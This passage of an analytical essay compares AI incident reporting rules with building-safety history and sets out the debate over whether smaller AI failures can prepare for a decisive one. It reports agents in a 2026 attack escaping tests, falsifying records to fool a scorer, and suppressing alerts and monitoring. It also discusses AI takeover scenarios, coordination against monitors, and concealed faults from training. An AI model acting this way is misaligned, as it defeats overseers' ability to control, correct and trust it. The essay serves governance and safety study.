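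- someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the deception clause can cover a near miss, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

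New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definitions but sets a much shorter deadline (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents involving systems the act classes as high-risk. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the New York, California and EU rules in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

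| Law | Deadline for a report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only certain cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | As in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | Not included |

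The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much depends on these definitions. Because nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, it would count as a critical safety incident in California only under the deception clause. Some agents did falsify their records, but mainly to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI was also testing hacking ability at the time, though the test wasn't designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could probably argue either side. The warning signs of May and June would almost certainly not have counted.

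An earlier version of the New York law might have better covered agents breaking out of a test environment. Its list of safety incidents included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", according to the National Law Review. However, that version also tied incidents to a high threshold of harm. The legislature dropped the list in March 2026 when it aligned the law with California's.

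Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. There is a reasonable case for defining reportable incidents narrowly, because models misbehave in small ways all the time and a regulator that received every example would have trouble finding the important ones. But structural engineers learned about dangerous roof planks from a school that collapsed when it was empty, which a law that required reports only after a death would have missed.

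It is also unclear how much other developers will learn from incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. CROSS, the confidential reporting scheme for structural engineers, also removes names, but it publishes individual cases with technical comments. These are far more useful to an engineer trying to avoid a similar incident than a count of incidents by type would be.

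Incident reports also have to include fairly little information. New York requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An official would learn of the incident but could not establish its cause from these details alone.

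Requiring AI developers to write safety plans resembles British building law after 1985, which set general aims. In California, a large developer must publish a plan describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law leaves the plan's content mostly to the company, so methods can improve without new legislation, but a weak plan can be legal.

Independent audits could help with compliance. A California bill would have required them every year from 2030, but the final law left them out. A California State Assembly committee had chosen the 2030 date because there were still few AI auditors. Illinois will be the first state to require annual audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors only check whether a company follows its own plan, they may faithfully enforce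 a bad plan, as the Long Beach school inspector did.

### Official responses to the July attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the attack. He relied on two older and broader laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

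The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. The orders could matter much more than the penalties, which may be small. If a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack as a separate violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $3.5 million.

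According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the state's investigators, who had a subpoena, of more than 80.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to the safeguards it had strengthened since July, including more isolated test environments and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI could make those changes in weeks without anyone's permission, but its competitors don't have to adopt them, and OpenAI could later relax them. A court order would be harder for OpenAI to undo, but it would bind only OpenAI.

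The lawsuit may also discourage other developers from disclosing failures, because Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. American law deals with this problem after building collapses by barring anyone from using NIST's reports in a suit for damages. But the complaint also criticises OpenAI for the incidents it kept quiet about, so silence carries a legal risk too.

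The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly as early as December 2026, after agents from the two companies hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions. It could fine them up to 3 percent of their yearly sales. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents were in tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If they are right, the investigations could find, as the Ronan Point inquiry did, that the rules didn't forbid a dangerous practice.

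### Code cycles and model releases

The time from a building failure to a new rule has varied widely. The Field Act took 30 days after Long Beach, the emergency change after Northridge took eight months, and Florida's first inspection law took 11 months. The Fifth Amendment took 22 months, and the first large set of code changes after the World Trade Center collapse took seven years. These differences are partly due to the difficulty of the engineering and the number of people who had to agree.

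The rules written quickly were rough. California's 2 percent figure of 1933 was too low, and Britain's figure of 5 pounds per square inch came from one explosion. Both were much better than no rule, and engineers later improved on them. This supports writing an imperfect AI rule early and revising it, but only if somebody does revise it, and the history of Class 0 shows what can happen when nobody does.

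AI developers move much faster than any of these bodies. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate, Google would release about 90 models during one three-year cycle of the International Building Code. Many would be variants of one another, so this count overstates how quickly the technology changes. But a technical rule written for one generation of models could still be out of date before a three-year cycle ended.

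Rules that describe an outcome should last longer than rules that set a number. Britain's rule on disproportionate damage has kept its basic meaning since 1985, while building methods and guidance have changed. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computing power used in training, and developers may learn to build dangerous models with less. So from 2027, the law requires a state department to review the main definitions and recommend changes every year, whereas the model building code gets a new edition every three years. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendations.

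Rapid turnover also has the advantage that a rule for new AI models would soon cover most of the models in use. Most users of a commercial model move to a newer one within a year or two, whereas old brick buildings stayed in use for decades after the Riley Act. The rule would not cover older models whose weights anyone can download.

A rule that took effect only at release would have come too late for the attack in July, because most of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. At Google's recent pace, a company could release seven models between summaries.

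## How many failures a field can afford

While investigators look for a cause and officials write a rule, systems with the same flaw stay in use, and more of them can fail. How many failures a field can withstand depends on how quickly it corrects a flaw, how many systems share the flaw, and whether people can recover from each failure. Simple models with invented numbers show how these factors interact, though each model omits things that would matter in practice.

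### The cost of a delay

Suppose a flaw causes λ failures a year, all of them bounded, and engineers remove it from every system T years after the first failure. On average, the flaw will cause this many failures in total:

1 + λT

The 1 is the failure that reveals the flaw, and λT is the number of failures that follow before the correction. If λ is 0.5, or one failure every two years, a three-year delay gives 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 failures, and a three-month delay gives about 1.1. A lesson can take a decade to pass through American standards and model codes, which would give 6.

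With the three-year delay, there is a 22 percent chance that no further failure happens before the correction, and a 19 percent chance that three or more do. People in a field that has no further failures might mistake this luck for evidence that their procedures are fast enough.

The model uses a constant λ, which is too optimistic for a technology that is spreading. If the number of flawed systems doubles every year, the three-year delay results in about 6 failures instead of 2.5, while the three-month delay still results in about 1.1.

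It also assumes that the first investigation finds the right cause. Suppose it has only an even chance of doing so, and that a wrong answer leaves the flaw in place until another failure prompts a new three-year investigation. The average then doubles to 5. A bad correction can also add a new flaw. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that most models of software reliability ignore this possibility, although there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do.

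A real field has many flaws, and the ones that cause failures most often tend to be found first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a military-style command and control system, whose engineers tried to fix a fault after each failure. The estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 units after the 130th. That average grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

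Learning from failure removes the most frequent flaws first, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. A flaw that causes a failure once in 5,000 years hardly matters if it crashes a program, but it matters a great deal if the first failure is a catastrophe.

### One failure or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run the same AI system, and each installation has a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a given year. On average, one installation fails per year, whether or not the failures are related.

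If the failures are independent, the chance of none in the first year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. That leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one failure, so a warning will probably come soon. The harm will also be limited, because the chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year is only about one in nine million.

Now suppose that one trigger sets off the flaw in every installation. Each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail together, and otherwise none fail. The average is still one failure per year, but no small failure comes first as a warning. The hospitals also have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without any failure, which they could easily mistake for a sign of good design.

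The average loss is the same in both cases only if nobody learns anything. Over 50 years without correction or replacement, it would be about 49 installations. If engineers can remove the flaw a year after the first failure, the average loss falls to about 2 in the independent case but stays at about 49 in the shared case, because the first failure leaves no working installations to correct.

Most real flaws are somewhere in between. Suppose the trigger has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and gives each installation a 10 percent chance of failing when it does. Each hospital's yearly risk is still 0.1 percent. There is usually no warning, but when the trigger comes, about 100 installations fail and 900 remain to be corrected. The Northridge earthquake was closer to this case, since many frames with the flawed joint did not crack.

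The hospitals could instead use ten different systems, with 100 installations of each. If the systems fail independently, the chance of losing all 1,000 installations at once is negligible. But a lesson from one system may not apply to the other nine. A flaw is easiest to learn from when every system has it but it causes failures at different times in different places.

Different designs may also fail together more often than their owners expect. Littlewood and Strigini discuss having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one version can compensate for another's errors. Experiments found that this helps, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

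Suppose two programs each fail on 1 percent of inputs. If they fail independently, both fail on about one input in 10,000. But if a tenth of the inputs are hard, and each program fails on 10 percent of the hard ones and none of the easy ones, both fail on one input in 1,000. Each program still fails on 1 percent of inputs, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, also rejects independent failure as an unproven assumption. The AI models that chose the same wrong answers in the leaderboard study may be a similar case.

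### When a failure can be the last

The independent hospitals could learn because each failure left people able to act on it. Now suppose that each failure has a chance q of being terminal. If q stays the same and the failures are independent, the chance of surviving m of them is

(1 − q)^m

If each failure has a q = 1 percent chance of being one the field can't recover from, the chance of getting through m = 100 failures without an unrecoverable one is 37 percent. A field willing to accept a 10 percent total risk of an unrecoverable failure could have 10 failures at q = 1 percent, 105 at 0.1 percent, and about 1,050 at 0.01 percent. For buildings, q is practically zero. No collapse has come close to leaving engineers unable to write another code, so the only limit is how many deaths people will tolerate.

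Delay does more harm when q, the chance that a failure is terminal, is above zero. Suppose a field has 40 flaws like the first one, each causing a failure every two years. With a three-year delay they cause about 100 failures, and if q is 1 percent, the field has a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. Cutting the delay to three months reduces the failures to about 45 and raises the chance of survival to 64 percent. Instant correction would raise it only to 67 percent, because each flaw must still cause one failure before anyone knows about it. To do better, people would have to find flaws before they cause failures or make each failure less likely to be terminal.

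We have no good reason to think q stays constant, since lessons from earlier failures might reduce it and more powerful systems might increase it. The table compares two series. In the first, q starts at 5 percent and falls by a fifth after each failure. In the second, it starts at 0.1 percent and grows by half after each failure.

| Failure | q, if falling | Chance of surviving this far | q, if rising | Chance of surviving this far |
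|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 95% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 4th | 2.6% | 86% | 0.3% | 99% |
| 7th | 1.3% | 82% | 1.1% | 97% |
| 10th | 0.7% | 80% | 3.8% | 89% |
| 12th | 0.4% | 79% | 8.6% | 77% |
| 16th | 0.2% | 78% | 44% | 21% |

In the falling series, the chance of survival never drops below about 78 percent, however many failures there are, because the risks of 5, 4, 3.2 percent and so on add up to only 25 percent. About half of that total comes from the first three failures. The chance of survival depends on both the starting risk and the speed of learning. If each lesson cut q by a tenth instead of a fifth, the chance of surviving an unlimited series would be about 60 percent.

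The rising series looks much safer at first, but after 12 failures its chance of survival is 77 percent, almost the same as in the falling series. The 12th failure alone carries a risk of nearly 9 percent, and four more failures reduce the chance of survival to 21 percent.

The dispute over AI is largely about which series is more accurate. People who expect lessons from today's systems to carry over to stronger ones think q will fall. Others think it will rise, because a more capable misaligned AI would be better at preventing people from correcting it. The two sides could agree about every failure so far, and even about the chance of surviving the first dozen, but still disagree about whether it is safe to continue.

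Growing capability can raise q while lessons from failures lower it. If capability multiplies q by 1.5 between failures and each lesson multiplies it by 0.8, q still grows by 20 percent each time. Lessons would have to cut q by a third after every failure to keep it level. Evidence that developers are learning therefore doesn't show that q is falling unless they are learning fast enough to outweigh the growth in capability.

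These models leave out some important possibilities. People might stop after a frightening failure, which would end the series early. They might learn from near misses, which do little harm, or from research that does not depend on failures. On the other hand, the first failure of a dangerous system could be terminal, with no smaller failures before it. Some people doubt that q is above zero for any AI system that developers are likely to build.

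### What a clean record can show

No AI failure so far has been terminal, but a record with no bad events is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Suppose an event has a chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound. If p were higher than that, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5 percent.

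*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the results were still compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

Under the 3/n rule, surviving 100 failures puts an upper bound of about 3 percent on q, the chance that a failure is terminal. If q were 3 percent, the chance of surviving the next 100 would be 5 percent. The rule is less accurate for small numbers, so for ten failures we use the exact formula, which gives an upper bound of 26 percent.

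However, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using an upper bound instead of a best estimate in later calculations, to be cautious, can backfire. It recommends using everything people already know about the risk. Before engineers had counted a single collapse, they had good reasons to think that a collapsing school would not end their profession. People agree much less about what the comparable reasons would be for advanced AI.

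Tests of AI models have the same limitation. AdvBench, a set of prompts that ask a model for harmful material, has 520 prompts, so a clean result leaves an upper bound of about 0.6 percent on the harm rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change an observer's beliefs. Suppose the observer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent. A clean result should reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two possible rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the probability drops only to about 44 percent. Clean results are therefore useful evidence about common harms but provide very little about rare ones.

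A sharper test can provide much more evidence per trial. Kaur gives the example of a test that would draw harmful behaviour from 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. One clean trial of it provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that look for a harm occurring once in 1,000. But this requires knowing those two percentages, and for terminal failures there are no past cases from which to measure them.

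Developers do not always publish enough information for anyone to apply the rule of three. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that some developers count a task with up to 30 attempts as a single result, and that a reported 0 percent may be rounded. Without the number of trials, the rule gives no bound on the failure rate.

Even when n is known, the meaning of a test record depends on how the system will be used. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed ten times at each step. The paper calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 percent, at 97.5 percent confidence. The record supports at least 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure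 sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test cannot confirm.

### The limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing it would take to show that software is extremely reliable. A common requirement for airliner systems was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

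Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If it fails at a constant rate and the observer knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing.

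An observer can start with other evidence, such as the quality of the design, but a short test then adds little to it. In one example, an observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at about 46 percent before the test.

The developer's track record does not provide enough assurance either. If an observer starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed in all n projects, the estimated chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 percent, which is far too low for a system whose failure could be terminal. The estimate also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software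 projects are.

Structural engineers also see few failures, but they can load a beam until it breaks and work out how it will behave under a lighter load. Such tests help them estimate very small chances of failure without waiting for buildings to fall. Software engineers can seldom extrapolate this way, because software usually fails on a particular combination of events rather than above some measurable level of stress, so a program that works under heavy use may still fail under light use.

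AI developers can run tests much faster than engineers could in 1993. But a million simulated sessions without a failure still leave an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, so a billion sessions with real users could produce up to 3,000 failures. In a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible, but added that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the method for judging its results can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since that depends on the system and the available evidence.

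One solution is to design the rest of the system so that nobody has to depend on such high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance that told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

### The record that survivors see

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors underestimate the danger of terminal failures because only survivors can read the record. Its example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. Of every 100 such histories, 50 have no eruption, 5 have an eruption that people survive, and 45 have an eruption that kills everyone. Survivors therefore find an eruption in 5 histories out of 55, or about 9 percent, when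 the true chance was 50 percent, 5.5 times as high.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence of a low risk. Suppose the chance of a terminal event each century is either 50 percent or 1 percent, and both seem equally likely at the start. Anyone alive after ten centuries will find no terminal event in the record in either case. But the chance of lasting that long is about 0.1 percent at the higher risk and 90 percent at the lower one, so survivors should favour the lower risk by roughly 900 to 1. Thomas concludes that this effect cancels the bias, and that a long historical record is a fair guide to the risk.

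Thomas's argument is convincing for a risk that stays the same over a long period. But people have a short record with capable AI, and the risk may be changing. Suppose they initially consider the falling and rising series in the table equally likely, and then survive six failures. The chance of surviving all six is 83 percent in the falling series and 98 percent in the rising one. Their survival should therefore make them 54 percent confident, up from 50, that q is rising. The seventh failure carries a risk of just over 1 percent in either series, but by the twelfth the risk is about twenty times higher in the rising series.

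## Whether smaller AI failures can prepare for a decisive one

Whether an AI failure makes the next one less dangerous depends largely on how far lessons from weaker systems hold for stronger ones. Some writers argue that nobody can check this beforehand in the case where it matters most, because the first failure of a powerful enough AI would be terminal. Many of their critics accept only part of this argument.

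### The argument for a first critical try

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims could recover. He calls a risk endurable if people can repair the damage or find ways to live with it, as they can after a car theft. A risk is terminal if it would destroy its victims or cripple them permanently, as a genocide would. An existential risk is one that is terminal for all of humanity.

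People learned to manage volcanoes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these disasters happened many times and left survivors. With an existential risk, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to foresee the danger and pay for precautions before they have ever experienced it. Bostrom's list of possible causes includes a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person.

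In Bostrom's account, people first created such a risk when they tested an atomic bomb. Some people were concerned at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but those responsible had to decide before the test and could not have learned anything from a failure.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies similar reasoning to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. He writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He accepts that they can gather plenty of information from weaker systems beforehand, but if a system that can kill everyone goes wrong, nobody will be left to learn from it.

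Yudkowsky expects that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas for making powerful AI safe work. He would settle for a powerful and useful AI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he worries that people will have only one try and a deadline. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can build a system able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

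The argument rests on three claims:

- Some AI system will be able to cause a terminal failure.
- Any test that people can safely fail differs from the dangerous case in ways that affect the result.
- A capable misaligned AI may behave well until it has a real chance of taking control.

### When a failure would be terminal

Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that part of the argument is true by definition, because nobody can learn from a failure that kills them. The same is true of sipping from a bottle of water that might contain poison, which people do without worrying because poison is so unlikely. The argument is alarming only if there is also some reason to think that failure is fairly likely.

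Joe Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote the essay, ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems could take control from all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four ways this could be true:

- One AI system could take over without help from any other.
- A group of AI systems could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- Many AI systems could each seize some power within a short period, without coordinating, and people could not recover.
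- The same could happen over a longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to avoid the single-system case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist. The coordinated case is harder to avoid, because people may need AI systems to guard against other AI systems. If a company uses one AI to stop another from hacking it, the company is safe only if the two don't cooperate. Preventing AI systems from communicating privately might help for a while, but Carlsmith doubts it would work on very capable ones.

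AI systems could also act at the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster might give many of them a better chance of success, or one system's attempt might prompt others to join in. Copies of the same model would presumably react similarly. Attempts spread further apart leave more time for correction. If two systems escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but a gap of a few days may be too short.

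Carlsmith adds that the ability to take over is a matter of degree. Developers may build a series of systems, each somewhat more likely to succeed if it tried to take over. They might then pass the first critical try without noticing, and passing it would not guarantee that the next system is safe.

### Gradual adoption and resilience

If AI gains influence slowly enough, its failures may stay bounded. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They agree that AI could transform society, but they object to treating it like a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades. He says of preparation for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

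In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. They want many defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

On this view, AI safety could learn from failure in much the same way as structural engineering did. If hospitals and power companies take years to hand over important work to AI, the early failures will happen while AI controls fairly little and people can still investigate, write rules and strengthen whatever was damaged.

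*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes much of this. It argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can keep AI under control without aligning it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a narrower objection. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

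Slow adoption seems a good reason to expect most commercial failures to be limited. It protects less against failures inside an AI company, such as the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. A developer may also hand its research over to AI much sooner than a hospital hands over the care of patients.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan calls his framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right about jobs, since employers need time to reorganise, but an AI that wanted to take control would not need to wait for them to do so.

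Resilience is valuable whichever side is right, because good defences against hacking would limit the damage from a weak system and might stop a stronger one from taking over. Carlsmith also recommends strengthening the world's defences so that no single AI could take over.

### Space probes and the Maginot Line

In 2026, Yudkowsky used three examples of projects that people could not repeat or repair to defend the claim that safe tests differ from the dangerous case.

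NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Engineers had built the lander to accept new software by radio in case they needed to fix problems from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another correction, and NASA never regained contact. Developers who plan to retrain or shut down an AI that misbehaves have a similar problem, because the failure may disable the means of correcting it.

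NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test parts in a vacuum chamber and understood the physics very well. But no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

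The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to prevent a sudden German victory. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940, German forces got through faster than expected, and France fell. The French had prepared carefully, partly based on the previous war, but they had no chance to apply what they learned from the defeat.

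These cases show that careful people can fail on the first try, but not how often they do, because Yudkowsky chose failures. Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example of a complex project that people got right the first time, by working on similar problems at lower stakes until they had good reason to be confident. Viking 1 itself landed successfully and worked for years.

Having only one try doesn't make failure likely. Germany had one chance to get through the Ardennes in 1940, and it succeeded. A misaligned AI that tried to take control might face the same difficulty as its developers, since it would be doing something new against opponents who could stop it. But a failed attempt would not necessarily prevent later ones.

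Two of the failures might have been avoided with information that people had or could have obtained. Testing the Viking update on a replica on Earth might have revealed the mistake in it. Some French war games had suggested that Germany could attack through the Ardennes, but the high command disregarded them. These cases suggest that preparation can help prevent failures, but that people may not act on what they learn from it. California's legislators, too, had evidence that unreinforced brick was unsafe long before the Long Beach schools collapsed.

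The losses of the two probes were also bounded failures, because the engineers survived to investigate them and build more spacecraft. Each probe was like a single building that nobody could repair, whereas Yudkowsky fears a failure that would wipe out the whole profession.

His more persuasive point is that engineers turn down projects they lack the theory for. NASA starts with a design that should work according to well-understood science, then puts enormous effort into preventing surprises. Aerospace engineers would refuse to make a contagious virus that stopped people from ageing, because no existing theory describes what such a virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers understand their models even less well than biologists understand ageing. The engineers investigating Champlain Towers South could calculate the load at which a slab would break away from its column, but AI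 developers have no comparable formula for when a model would turn against them.

### How much transfer is enough

Yudkowsky compares the problem to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars does not settle the question, because a dishonest person has good reason to repay it and wait for a better opportunity. Likewise, a misaligned AI has this reason to cooperate only until it is able to win.

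A safe test, by definition, cannot give an AI a real opportunity to do terminal harm. Whether an AI would behave differently if it had that opportunity is an empirical question. An AI with no wish for control would behave the same way in either case.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He disagrees with the view, which he thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky sometimes slips into, that they can learn little about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He expects researchers to get useful feedback from small models of alignment failures and from trying to understand how AI systems work internally.

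Christiano also argues that developers can keep training a system as its abilities gradually increase, so that each step resembles the one before. Alignment would then not have to survive one drastic leap from low to high intelligence. He expects AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, which would help people learn faster.

In 2026, Yudkowsky replied to the general point about gradual change. He wrote that German battalions also came out of the Ardennes one after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between the first and the second. Gradual progress helps only if people can investigate and correct a problem before the next step. Christiano himself thinks AI could go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it unrecognisably in years rather than decades, and possibly in months. The shortest gap between a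 building failure and a new rule in this history was the 30 days before California's Field Act, and even that could be long by comparison.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, critics said the real disagreement is over how much earlier experience will transfer. They argued that his historical examples show that a problem can be very hard despite such experience, but cannot show how hard alignment is. One critic added that the claim these examples support is much weaker than Yudkowsky's own view that disaster is very likely.

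A defender of Yudkowsky answered that he had always asked whether people would learn enough, and that critics kept replying that they would learn something. Knowing that paintings bring in money doesn't tell someone whether selling them will cover this month's rent. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Mars Observer. NASA had learned a great deal from earlier missions, and the probe would have failed much sooner without that knowledge, but NASA had not learned enough to get it into orbit.

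As an invented example, suppose a powerful AI could have ten separate faults, any of which would be fatal, and earlier work gives a 90 percent chance of having fixed each one. The chance of having fixed all ten is only about 35 percent. If the chance for each fault is 99 percent, the chance of having fixed all ten rises to about 90 percent. The example assumes that the faults are independent and that no other defence would prevent a disaster. If one method fixed most of the faults together, the odds would be much better.

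The critics in the 2026 exchange were therefore right that no one knew how much the lessons of smaller failures would transfer to a decisive one. Yudkowsky's defender was also right that showing some would transfer does not settle whether smaller failures can prepare us, and neither side had a way to measure how much would.

Christiano also concedes that companies can probably make valuable AI products without solving alignment, so "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late." He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not so much harder for science. Some products may be an exception because nobody will buy them until they are better aligned. For example, an electricity company would not let an AI run its grid if the AI kept doing unsafe things.

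But customers mostly press developers to fix faults they can see. Californian builders sold welded steel frames for decades with weak joints hidden behind ceilings.

### Corrections that hide the fault

Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth looks at what happens when they can't see what goes wrong. He gives the example of a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also stop the program from reporting others. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as many problems as before, and over time probably more.

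Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, has the same weakness. People judge a model's output, and training makes the model more likely to produce what they liked. This corrects faults that people notice but also favours those they systematically overlook, even if the model is not very capable and does not intend to deceive anyone.

Some problems stay hidden because they take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a short laboratory test would not have revealed its harm to people. That took decades of exposure across the whole population.

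Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems and humanity has survived. He answers that until recently, humans could not easily have wiped themselves out. So the claim that hidden faults could be fatal to humanity still depends on some AI being powerful enough to cause extinction.

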